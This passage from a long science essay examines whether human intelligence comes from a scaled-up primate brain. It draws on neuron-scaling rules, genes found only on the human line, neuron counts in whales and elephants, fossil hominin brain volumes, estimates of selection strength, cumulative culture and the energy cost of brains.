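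Each rule is also based on few species, and related species are not independent evidence, because they inherited many of the same features. Herculano-Houzel chose not to correct for this, but she did check the primate rule on five more species, which fitted it. The rodent and primate exponents also differ by far more than their margins of error. For cortical volume, *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* gives a 95% range of 1.54 to 1.76 in rodents and 0.78 to 1.16 in primates.

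That second range leaves more doubt about humans. Macaques had the largest brains among the first six primates, and ours are about sixteen times as heavy. Humans have about 14.5 times as many cortical neurons as capuchins. With exponents between 0.78 and 1.16, the human cortex could be 8 to 22 times as large as the capuchin's, so a human brain could be somewhat unusual for a primate and still fall within the range.

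### When the packing changed

Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas compared 41 species from six groups of mammals. Primates were the only group with their own rule relating the mass of the cortex to its number of neurons. Rodents share a rule with hoofed mammals, moles and shrews, and afrotherians, a group that includes elephants and elephant shrews. For the whole brain, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* reports similar exponents for afrotherians (1.45) and for rodents and rabbits (1.50), although the two lineages separated more than 100 million years ago.

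The simplest explanation is that early mammals all followed the rodent-like rule and that primates later stopped following it. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues propose that some change on the primate line nearly stopped neurons from getting bigger as the cortex gained more of them. On the dates used earlier, this change would have happened after the primate and rodent lines split about 80 million years ago and before the living primates began to diverge some 15 million years later.

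The path from a small early mammal to a human has two parts. Getting from a monkey to a human is consistent with simply enlarging the brain, at least in the number of neurons per gram. Getting from a rat-like ancestor to a monkey also required a change in how neurons grow. This is compatible with the scaling argument if the change only affected how neurons are packed, so that primates could add more of them without needing an enormous head. Early primates were small animals, and the change alone did not give them large brains. It may just have removed an obstacle to evolving them later.

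The change in primates may also have involved more than packing neurons closer together. A neuron's size includes the branches through which it receives and sends signals, so a brain whose neurons stay small as their number increases is wired differently from one whose neurons grow. Rodents and primates also differ in how fast their white matter, the bundles of long-distance connections, grows with the number of neurons. Nobody has shown whether a rodent-style brain with 16 billion cortical neurons would work as well as ours.

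There is some evidence that denser packing isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. The raccoon has twice as many neurons as expected in every part of its brain, and birds also have very densely packed neurons.

### What else changed on the human line

The primate rule relates only the mass of a brain to its number of neurons, so the human brain's fit to the rule doesn't establish that it is just a "scaled-up primate brain". A human brain with completely different connections would fit equally well if its neurons took up the same space. Evidence about genes, growth and the proportions of different brain areas is needed to tell whether the human brain differs only in size.

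Geneticists have found several genes that exist only on the human line and are active in the growing cortex. *ARHGAP11B* arose as a partial copy of an older gene after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. When experimenters added it to mouse embryos, the embryos made more of the dividing cells that produce neurons, and in marmoset fetuses it produced a larger and more folded cortex. The *NOTCH2NL* genes keep such cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor to anthropoid brain expansion* proposes that extra copies of a stretch of protein-coding DNA drove the increase in neurons from monkeys to apes to humans. Humans have more copies than other apes, and apes more than monkeys, but this correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment on an embryo.

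All of these genes seem to increase the number of neurons, which fits the view that the human brain evolved by plain enlargement. They show that enlargement needed new mutations, but a few mutations with large effects would fit easily into the 280,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees.

*SRGAP2C*, another gene found only on the human line, affects the brain's wiring. In mice it makes the connections between neurons mature more slowly and leaves them more numerous, which could affect how an animal learns even if its brain stayed the same size. Another gene, *TKTL1*, may affect the number of neurons. The version most people have today produces a protein that differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid, and in experiments it led to more of the cells that make neurons. Neanderthal brains were about as big as ours, so if the effect is real, two human species could have had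 different numbers of neurons in brains of the same size.

Humans also grow up slowly. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* attributes the size and structure of the human brain mainly to a longer period of growth, with fast fetal brain growth continuing into early infancy. It credits this to changes in how a few regulators control other genes, which looks like a fairly simple change. The resulting long childhood provides the extra learning time that Shulman emphasized, but it may not be a separate human adaptation. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which Herculano-Houzel found that the age of sexual maturity varies with the number of cortical neurons across species, including humans.

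The hardest evidence to interpret concerns the *association areas*, the parts of the cortex that combine information instead of dealing mainly with one sense or with movement. If these had grown much more than the rest, the human brain would differ in design as well as size. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain* (2016) covers a study by Herculano-Houzel's group that found no relative increase in neurons in the prefrontal region, the association area at the front of the brain. Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo reached a different conclusion in 2013. In their analysis of primate brains, the pattern most closely tied to overall size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between species. They thought great apes and humans stood out for the expansion of particular systems, including prefrontal connections,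 as well as for larger brains.

When Muehlhauser asked Herculano-Houzel about this, she saw no conflict, because brain areas can grow at different rates while each keeps its usual relation between mass and number of neurons. Squirrels, for instance, have an enormous visual centre in the midbrain, and moles have more neurons for smell than in their whole cortex. She also thought the differences Smaers found were very small. Her answer is consistent with the neuron-scaling rule, but it allows the kind of rearrangement that would count against premise 3. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway goes further and, according to *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, considers reorganisation at least as important as growth.

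### More neurons and more intelligence

Plain enlargement can explain human intelligence only if more neurons make an animal cleverer. Capuchins have much higher encephalization quotients than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests, which is a problem for Dubois's idea that intelligence depends on brain size relative to body size. Herculano-Houzel cites a 2007 analysis of many such tests, in which Robert Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size best predicted how well a non-human primate species performed. Since primate brains gain mass and neurons at nearly the same rate, this result is equally consistent with performance depending on the number of neurons.

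*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the evidence linking neuron counts to intelligence ambiguous even in primates, the group whose cognition researchers have studied most. The paper is part of a dispute about how clever dinosaurs were.

Another difficulty is the size of the steps between species. A baboon has 2.9 billion cortical neurons, a gorilla probably has 8 to 9 billion and a human has about 16 billion, so the gorilla has about three times as many as the baboon, but the human has only about twice as many as the gorilla. If intelligence simply rose with the number of cortical neurons, a gorilla should surpass a baboon by at least as much as a human surpasses a gorilla. Herculano-Houzel suggests that neurons work in combination, so their benefits may rise exponentially and perhaps pass a threshold. That could be true, but it would fit almost any pattern unless we can say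 beforehand where the threshold lies. Cumulative culture offers another explanation, since a modest advantage in learning from others could grow over many generations into a very large difference in what people can do.

Elephants and whales are a better test, because their brains are bigger than ours.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
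|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 1.8 g | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Capuchin | 52 g | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 | 16 |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 | 3.2 |
| African elephant | 4.4 kg | 257 | 5.6 |

Herculano-Houzel expected elephants to have fewer neurons than humans. They have three times as many, but 98% of these are in the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, and elephants have 45. Her best guess is that the extra neurons control the trunk, which weighs about 90 kilograms and can make very delicate movements. She concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex limits intelligence, provided the cerebellum has enough to support it.

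This is reasonable anatomy, and she had already stressed cortical neurons in 2009. Still, the count contradicted her prediction about the whole brain, and she then restricted the hypothesis to the cortex, where humans have more neurons than elephants. The elephant can't confirm the narrower version, because it was one of the reasons for adopting it. Whales could, because nobody had yet dissolved a whale's brain to count its neurons.

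Stereology had put the number of cortical neurons at 12.8 billion in the minke whale and over 37 billion in the pilot whale, more than twice the human figure. If the pilot whale estimate were right, either pilot whales would be more intelligent than people or the number of cortical neurons would be a bad measure of intelligence. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues divided half the cortex of one minke whale into 148 blocks, dissolved each block, and doubled the resulting neuron count. They got 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate for the minke whale and close to the 3.4 billion that the non-primate rule gives for a cortex of that mass.

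They blame the earlier figure on undersampling. The older study looked at 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons in each brain, probably fewer than one on average per patch examined. Neuron density in their own whale varied almost fourfold between blocks, so the choice of patches could easily distort the total. The two methods agree much better on glia, which are far more common and so easier to sample. The new method therefore probably didn't lose most of the cells.

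Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also had only one whale, though they note that individual mice differ from the average by about 50%, much less than the fourfold disagreement over whales. They partly defend their low count by pointing out that it fits the rule for other mammals, which is circular if the question is whether whales follow that rule. The lower count still seems more likely for now. It would place whales between monkeys and great apes in cortical neurons, and the researchers predict only about 5 billion even for the blue whale.

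This removes an apparent counterexample, but it doesn't show that whales are only as clever as you would expect from their neuron count. A whale's neurons may not be equivalent to a monkey's. Those in the minke whale's cortex have shorter branches and fewer points of contact than a giraffe's, and all contain a protein involved in producing heat, perhaps because a brain in cold water needs warming. Whales and monkeys also live such different lives that it's hard to design a fair test for both.

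Comparisons within one species avoid most of these problems, because the animals have the same sort of brain and can take the same tests. The results are mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and reportedly do better on some tasks, but in laboratory mice, researchers found no link between neuron count and performance. In people, large reviews of brain scans have found a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume would account for about 4% to 9% of the variation in scores.

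This modest link between brain size and ability may have little to do with the number of neurons. The lightest of the five women's brains in Goriely's data weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying the rule for species to individuals, and she found no relation between brain size and number of neurons among rats of the same age. But brains can only have evolved through differences between individuals. A weak connection between size and ability would be enough for selection to act on over thousands of generations, provided the differences were partly heritable and cleverer individuals left more offspring.

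## How fast brains grew in fossil primates and hominins

If selection enlarged the brain by acting on small differences between individuals, fossil skulls should show how fast those differences added up. Brains decay, but the braincase fits closely around them, so palaeontologists measure the space inside it, the *endocranial volume*. The older method is to cast the inside of the skull and measure how much water the cast displaces. Many researchers now scan the skull with X-rays and calculate the volume on a computer.

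Many fossil skulls are broken or squashed, so researchers have to reconstruct the missing parts. If one side is gone, they can mirror the other, as in *New fossil remains of Homo naledi from the Lesedi Chamber, South Africa*. *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* describes filling in a damaged skull by digitally bending another Neanderthal's skull until its landmarks match those of the damaged one. The result depends partly on which skull the researchers use, though perhaps not very much. In *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, researchers reconstructed one skull many times, using 13 fossils and an average modern human as templates, and the resulting shapes differed less than two people's skulls usually do.

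*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) reports that the internal volume of a skull from Ngawi in Java was 870 cubic centimetres (cc) when measured by water displacement and 959 cc when measured by scanning, a difference of 10%. Tattersall and colleagues suspect that the condition of a skull usually matters more than the method. Dates are also uncertain. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) puts the standard error at generally 5% to 8% of a fossil's age, or roughly 100,000 years for a skull 1.5 million years old. These errors don't cast doubt on a threefold increase in brain volume, but they are as large as many of the differences between neighbouring species.

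### Bodies grew before brains

Mammal brains did not start growing as soon as the dinosaurs were gone. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) added 34 new scans of early mammal skulls to existing data, half of them from the first 10 million years after the extinction. Earlier researchers lacked good skulls from that period. Some inferred from later species that relative brain size rose right after the extinction, while others thought brains had grown only in proportion to bodies.

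The new skulls show that brains grew more slowly than bodies, so brain size relative to the body fell, which fitted neither view. It rose only in the Eocene, 56 to 34 million years ago, separately in the groups that led to horses, whales, carnivores, rodents and primates. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that the survivors could at first succeed by growing into the empty niches for large animals, and that larger brains became worthwhile once those niches filled and competition increased. The fossils are better evidence for the order of these changes than for their cause.

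This early history somewhat supports premise 4 of the scaling argument, since mammals with plenty of opportunities went 10 million years without evolving larger brains relative to their bodies. But the Eocene brains also had different proportions. The neocortex covered more of the surface, the parts that help control eye movements grew, and the parts that handle smell became a smaller share of the brain. Because rodents had their own Eocene increase, a living rat probably also has a larger brain for its body than the ancestor it shares with us.

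Large brains also seem to have evolved more than once among primates, with living baboons and macaques acquiring theirs independently of apes. *Cerebral complexity preceded enlarged brain size and reduced olfactory bulbs* describes a monkey that lived in Kenya about 15 million years ago. Its brain was only 36 cc, even though Old World monkeys had separated from apes some 10 million years earlier. The brain was already folded in a complicated way, which suggests that the surface of the brain could become more complex before the brain grew, although this evidence comes from a single skull.

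### The hominin series

The volumes below are those compiled by Tattersall and colleagues. Most of the dates are theirs too, and the others are conventional estimates.

| Species | Approximate date (Ma) | Average volume (cc) | Range (cc) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 | 360–370 | – | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 | 300–350 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
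| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3.0–2.0 | 461 | 400–560 | 9 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.6–0.2 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 0.2–0.04 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 0.05–0.01 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
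| *Homo sapiens*, recent | today | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

The first hominins had slightly smaller brains than living chimpanzees, whose brains average 405 cc. Hominin brains grew by only about a fifth in the first four million years or so after the split from the chimpanzee lineage, then tripled in the last three million years. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the early part of this threefold increase was largely due to larger bodies, while brains grew more independently of body size over the last 500,000 years.

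### Within species or between them

A rare mutation with a large effect might produce a sudden jump in brain size within a single lineage. Selection on ordinary variation should look more gradual, although a few thousand years of fast selection would also look like a jump in the fossil record. Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* that the average brain size of all hominins can rise in three ways: existing species can evolve larger brains, new species can appear with large brains, or species with small brains can die out.

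They grouped skulls from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago into periods of 300,000 years and calculated how much each process contributed. As a simplified example, suppose the first period has two species, with brain volumes of 440 and 500 cc. By the next period, the smaller-brained species has died out, the other has grown to 550 cc, and a new species has appeared with 700 cc. The average rises from 470 to 625 cc, an increase of 155. Growth within the surviving species adds 50. The extinction adds 30, because the survivor started 30 above the old average. The new species adds 75 by raising the average from 550 to 625.

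For the real skulls, Du and colleagues attributed 88% of the increase in brain size to growth within species if they divided the skulls into few species, and 64% if they divided them into more. The arrival of larger-brained *Homo* and the loss of smaller-brained species contributed most around 2 million years ago and again around 1.4 to 1.1 million years ago. When they ignored species and tested six patterns of change on the whole series, gradual growth fitted by far the best.

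Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls from the whole hominin record. They split the age of each skull into the average age of its species and the skull's own distance from that average. The species average should predict brain size if brains grew mainly because new species replaced old ones, and the distance from the average should predict it if brains grew within species. Only the distance from the average predicted brain size, after allowing for body mass and for how closely the species were related. The result held when they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different dates, family trees and classifications of doubtful fossils.

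Brain size also increased faster within more recent species. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, likewise found that brain size relative to body size rose at an accelerating rate. One would expect this pattern if larger brains and culture each made the other more useful, though other causes could also produce it.

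The Püschel study's correction for body size is weaker than the rest of its analysis. No body mass was available for 184 of the 285 skulls, so the researchers filled the gaps mainly by drawing at random from the range known for each species. Random values can't show a link between brain size and body size within a species, even if one exists. Püschel and colleagues note that this link is weak within living primate species, which makes the problem less serious, but some of the brain growth they found could still reflect larger bodies.

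Tattersall and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species. They see no growth in East Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, then a sharp increase with *Homo heidelbergensis*. Much depends on which species the fossils are assigned to. In Java, average brain volume rose from 917 cc at Sangiran, over a million years ago, to 986 cc at Sambungmacan and 1,148 cc at Ngandong, about 110,000 years ago. This is growth within a species if all these skulls belong to *Homo erectus*, but much of it becomes a difference between species if the Ngandong people were a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible.

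The choice of time scale has a similar effect. Gingerich combined 233 skulls from 14 earlier studies without assigning them to species. With periods of 100,000 years, he found little change in brain size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change until 0.7 million, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. With periods of 50,000 years, he could no longer distinguish the growth phases from random change. With periods of 200,000 years, the phases of little change looked random instead of stable. Du's finding of gradual growth is therefore compatible with long pauses.

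For the scaling argument, it matters more that brains grew in several places. In Europe, the people of Sima de los Huesos in Spain averaged 1,233 cc about 450,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals, who probably descended from their population, averaged 1,415 cc. Brains also grew in *Homo erectus* in Java and in our own ancestors in Africa. Carter's observation selection effect can't explain the growth in Java or among Neanderthals, because neither was the main line leading to us. The growth itself therefore can't have depended on a single lucky event in one lineage, though an earlier mutation in their common ancestor could have made it possible in all of them.

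### How little selection the growth required

The average rate follows from the start and end of the series. Suppose volume rose from 400 to 1,350 cc in 3 million years, with generations of 25 years. The proportional growth per generation was

$$\frac{\ln(1350/400)}{3{,}000{,}000/25} = \frac{1.22}{120{,}000} \approx 0.00001$$

or 0.001%. For a brain of 1,000 cc, that is a hundredth of a cubic centimetre. Among living people the standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average, so brains grew by about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. Gingerich gets nearly the same long-term rate by fitting a line through all 233 skulls.

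The *breeder's equation* converts this into a strength of selection:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $R$ is the change in the average from one generation to the next. The *selection differential* $S$ is the average of the parents, weighted by how many surviving children each has, minus the average of the whole population. The *heritability* $h^2$ is the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. If parents average one standard deviation above the population mean and heritability is 0.5, their children will average half a standard deviation above it.

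*Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness* reports a heritability of 0.66 in 542 free-ranging monkeys. Estimates for people are higher, with *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development* giving 90% for total brain volume in one Dutch sample. With the monkey figure,

$$S = \frac{0.0001}{0.66} \approx 0.00015$$

standard deviations per generation. A person whose brain was 10% larger than average would have needed only 0.015% more surviving children than average. If the average was two, that comes to three extra children for every 10,000 such people.

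Nobody could observe selection this weak in a living population. The monkey study found no link between brain size and reproductive success, but detecting an advantage of 0.015% would take nearly 200 million animals if the standard deviation of the number of offspring is about equal to the mean. The study can rule out strong selection on brain size in those monkeys, but not selection as weak as the hominin average.

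Ordinary selection would have been much faster. If having a 10% larger brain had led to even 1% more children in every generation, the whole increase would have taken about 1,850 generations, or 46,000 years, provided heritable variation did not run out. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so its benefits and drawbacks were probably both substantial and nearly cancelled out. Brain size would then have stayed close to the best size for each way of life, and grown as that best size slowly increased. Du and colleagues similarly propose that selection favoured larger brains on average but was interrupted by long periods of little change.

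The slow rate alone doesn't rule out the possibility that brain growth was limited by the wait for new mutations. In the ape-like population used earlier, a particular mutation with a 1% advantage takes about 6 million years to arise and succeed. If 50 different mutations could each enlarge the brain by 5%, one would succeed every 125,000 years or so. The 25 needed for the whole increase would then take about 3 million years, which matches the fossils well.

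But in that case a population should have had little heritable variation in brain size before the next mutation arose. People and monkeys have a great deal of it, and volumes at Sima de los Huesos alone ranged from 1,057 to 1,436 cc. Selection could act on this variation in every generation. The genes found only on the human line show that some new mutations contributed, but growth probably didn't stop for lack of them. The calculation can't rule out that growth had to wait until some other innovation, such as a step towards language, made a larger brain worth having.

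Du and colleagues took a typical strength of selection from studies of living animals, under which a 10% larger trait brings about 2.8% more offspring, and calculated that it would make brains grow by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years. Brains grew more slowly than this within species in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago, but on average, selection half as strong would have been enough to match the observed growth. By contrast, the calculation above implies selection nearly 200 times weaker than the typical value.

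The discrepancy comes mainly from the amount of heritable variation. Du and colleagues put it at 0.006%, measured as the genetic variance divided by the square of the average. A standard deviation of 10% and a heritability of 0.66 give $0.1^2 \times 0.66$, or 0.66%, about a hundred times as much. Their figure also came from data on living people, so its low value is hard to explain. With the higher figure, steady selection of typical strength would have produced impossibly large brains within one 300,000-year period, which greatly strengthens their conclusion that selection was not steady.

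Chance could also have contributed to the increase. In a breeding population of 10,000, it typically changes average brain size by 0.008 standard deviations in a generation, about 80 times the average change from selection. But most of these random changes cancel out, and over 120,000 generations they would typically add up to fewer than 3 standard deviations in either direction, compared with the 12 that brains gained. Chance alone would rarely produce so large an increase unless populations were far smaller than 10,000 for most of that time.

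The average also doesn't show how selection varied. If all the growth happened during Gingerich's two growth phases, the selection needed in those phases rises to 0.0004 standard deviations, which is still tiny. If it happened in only 1,200 of the 120,000 generations, selection in those generations was 0.015 standard deviations. Brains could also have grown quickly and shrunk again many times, leaving a small net gain. Fossils dated to the nearest 100,000 years can't distinguish these histories. In all of them, brains sometimes grew much faster than the average rate, which makes brain growth look easier than that rate suggests.

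Selection may not have acted on brain size directly. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains grow because brain size is genetically linked to the number of ovarian follicles that mature late in development, and selection favours more of these follicles. The link arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and, apparently, cumulative culture. The model shows that brains could have grown this way, but matching seven species doesn't establish that they did.

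### What brain size leaves unexplained

Stone tools came before large brains. Du and colleagues cite tools from Kenya that are 3.3 million years old, when hominins had brains of around 450 cc. Tattersall and colleagues think that making even simple stone tools is beyond what living great apes do, yet australopith brains did not grow noticeably after the invention. By Gingerich's dates, growth started more than a million years later. Better tools may have improved the diet enough to support a larger brain, but hominins evidently didn't need one to make the first tools. Technology and brain size correspond more closely about 600,000 years ago, when *Homo heidelbergensis* appeared and hominins began to make throwing spears, tools with handles, and shelters.

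Some hominins kept small brains until very recently. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of 465 to 610 cc. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. It was about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 cc. It made sophisticated stone tools with about a third as many neurons as we have, if the primate neuron-scaling rule applied to it. Tattersall and colleagues think both species probably came from lines whose brains had always been small for their bodies. If *Homo floresiensis* instead descended from *Homo erectus*, its brain shrank by about half. Either way, walking upright and making tools did not guarantee brain growth, which fits the view that a larger brain's benefits outweighed its drawbacks only in some circumstances.

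Neanderthals, by contrast, had brains about as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* who replaced them, and in Püschel's analysis they had the fastest brain growth of any species. Anyone who explains human success by brain size has to explain why only *Homo sapiens* survived. Neanderthals may have been just as intelligent but less numerous, or their brains may have differed in ways that volume doesn't show. Their extinction doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, because a population can lose to a larger one that is no more intelligent.

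Human brains may have shrunk since the Ice Age. Tattersall and colleagues compare an average of 1,499 cc in 29 late Ice Age skulls with 1,330 cc in more than 500 recent ones, a drop of 11%. They suggest that symbolic thinking needed less brain tissue to do the same work, so the extra tissue wasted energy. Other researchers doubt that brains shrank. After Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago, Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data a year later and found no such decline. The size of the drop also depends on the modern sample. Gingerich cites a series of 906 people whose brain weights imply an average of only 1,244 cc, which is lower than Tattersall's modern average by about half the supposed shrinkage.

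Human brains reached roughly their modern size long before people did most of what they have done with them, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that size alone explains human abilities. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which many researchers count as early *Homo sapiens*, are about 300,000 years old and had brain volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 cc. Tattersall and colleagues place the first symbolic behaviour around 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and writing about 5,000. If brains hardly changed in size between Jebel Irhoud and the first cities, something other than size must explain the difference in what people could do.

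Cumulative culture is the obvious candidate, but its starting date is uncertain. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make ancient stone tools and concluded in 2024 that people were building on earlier generations' techniques by about 600,000 years ago. That would put the beginning of cumulative culture near the start of Gingerich's last phase of growth, when culture and brain growth could have reinforced each other. In that case, the long delay came after culture began but before it became rich.

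A small change in how well people preserve knowledge can explain such a delay. Suppose that in each generation a group adds 1% to its stock of techniques and forgets 1.1%. The stock dwindles until little remains except what individuals can work out for themselves. If the group forgets only 0.9%, the stock doubles about every 17,000 years. That is too slow for anyone to notice, but over 300,000 years the stock becomes more than 100,000 times as large. Slightly better memory could make the difference, and so could language or having more people in contact with one another, so that a technique survives the death of the person who knew it best.

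Culture is therefore an alternative to brain size as an explanation of what modern people can do, but it conflicts less with the scaling argument as Shulman presents it, because he includes learning from others among the reasons larger brains became worthwhile. Chimpanzees also learn from each other without building up much technology, so the human brain must contribute something. We can't tell from the fossils whether that contribution came from having more of the same tissue or from a change in how it was organised.

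## The energy a brain costs

If the drawbacks of a larger brain nearly cancelled its benefits for most of human evolution, the main drawback was probably the energy it uses. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) reports that the adult human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy despite being only 2% of its mass, while the brains of other vertebrates use between 2% and 10%.

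Most of this energy goes into signalling. Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane move charged atoms across it, creating a voltage between the inside and the outside. When the neuron sends or receives a signal, some of the charge flows back, and the pumps have to restore it. Herculano-Houzel cites an estimate that nearly 80% of a neuron's energy goes to signals that use glutamate, the brain's most common chemical messenger, and 13% to maintaining the voltage at rest. A brain can't save much energy by doing less. Looking at something raises energy production in the visual cortex by only 8% to 12%, and even anaesthesia deep enough to cause unconsciousness cuts the brain's consumption by only about 45%. An animal with a large brain therefore has to keep feeding it when food is short.

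To find the cost per neuron, Herculano-Houzel combined her counts with published measurements of glucose use in the brains of awake mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and people. The number of neurons varied 1,200-fold across these species, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold. The average came to about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day per billion neurons. At that rate, a rat's brain costs 1.2 kcal a day, a macaque's 38, an orangutan's about 180 and a human's 516. (Birds' neurons seem to use less.)

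The human figure of 516 kcal a day is higher than the usual estimate of 20% of resting energy use. A 70-kilogram person uses about 1,700 kcal a day at rest, so 516 kcal would be 30%. The oxygen measurements in the same paper imply that the brain uses only about 380 kcal, or 22%. The brain doesn't fully burn all the glucose it takes up, which may explain part of the difference.

A brain's energy use also depends on where its neurons are. On average, a neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. According to *From fossils to mind*, the human cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but uses only about 10% of its energy, while the cortex has 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60%. Under the rule of 6 kcal per billion neurons, an elephant's 257 billion neurons would use about 1,500 kcal a day. With separate rates for the two structures, an elephant's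 cortex and cerebellum together would use only about 310 kcal a day, similar to a human's.

Children's brains take a larger share of the body's energy than adults' brains do. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used existing brain scans to calculate glucose use from birth to adulthood. The brain's share peaks at around age four or five, according to PsyPost. Researchers had believed that it peaked at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. At the peak, the brain uses glucose at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of all the energy the child needs in a day. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* links the peak to the density of connections between neurons, which is highest at about the same time. Growth doesn't explain the peak, because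 the brain has nearly finished growing by that age.

### A smaller gut for a larger brain

Aiello and Wheeler (1995) proposed the best-known account of how human ancestors met the brain's energy needs, the *expensive-tissue hypothesis*. They started from the observation that mammals with large brains for their size don't generally have high resting metabolic rates. If the brain uses more energy and the body's total stays the same, some other part of the body must use less.

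Aiello and Wheeler therefore looked for a human organ that used a lot of energy and was unusually small. Muscle was a poor candidate because it uses little energy at rest. Brain tissue needs about 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. The liver and the gut use about as much energy as the brain does, but only the gut is markedly small for the size of the human body. Aiello and Wheeler inferred that a reduction in the gut had offset the growth of the brain.

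The gut would have to be roughly a kilogram lighter to offset the energy used by the larger brain. An increase from a chimpanzee's 405 cc to a modern human's 1,350 cc adds a little under a kilogram of brain. If a 1.5-kilogram brain uses 380 kcal a day, the added tissue uses about 240 kcal a day, and gut tissue uses about the same amount per kilogram. A gut that much smaller could process only food that is easy to digest, so the hypothesis also requires a better diet.

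However, an animal that switches to richer food may evolve a smaller gut whether or not its brain grows, so the small human gut doesn't by itself prove that the energy saved made the larger brain possible. If the trade-off is general, other species with large brains should also have small guts.

Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested this in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, using organs from 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They compared animals by fat-free body mass because fat uses little energy but adds weight, which makes every organ look small for the body. They found no tendency for mammals with larger brains to have smaller guts, hearts, lungs, kidneys, spleens or livers.

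This result is strong evidence against a general rule in mammals, so the comparison with other mammals no longer supports the hypothesis for humans. But it doesn't rule out a trade-off in one lineage. Humans do have small guts, and the study included only 23 primates. According to National Geographic's account of the study, it was still unclear whether primates, and humans in particular, are a special case. Some fish do show the trade-off. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that cichlids in Lake Tanganyika with larger brains have smaller guts, and guppies bred for larger brains follow the same pattern.

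Navarrete and colleagues found that mammals with larger brains tend to have less fat. Fat and intelligence may be alternative protections against hunger, since fat stores energy and intelligence helps an animal find food. Carrying a lot of fat also makes moving more tiring. Humans are an exception, with large brains and a lot of fat. Our fat can keep the brain supplied through a month when food is scarce, though it doesn't reduce the energy the brain uses over a year.

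### Eating more, growing slowly and getting help

Aiello and Wheeler thought the human metabolic rate was ordinary, so the body had to use less energy elsewhere to support a large brain. Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016) challenged that assumption in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*. Researchers now measure daily energy use by giving people or animals water labelled with rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The labelled hydrogen leaves the body in water, while the labelled oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. From the difference, researchers calculate how much carbon dioxide the body produced and therefore how much energy it used. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* calls the older predictions, which added up resting metabolism and activity, essentially wrong.

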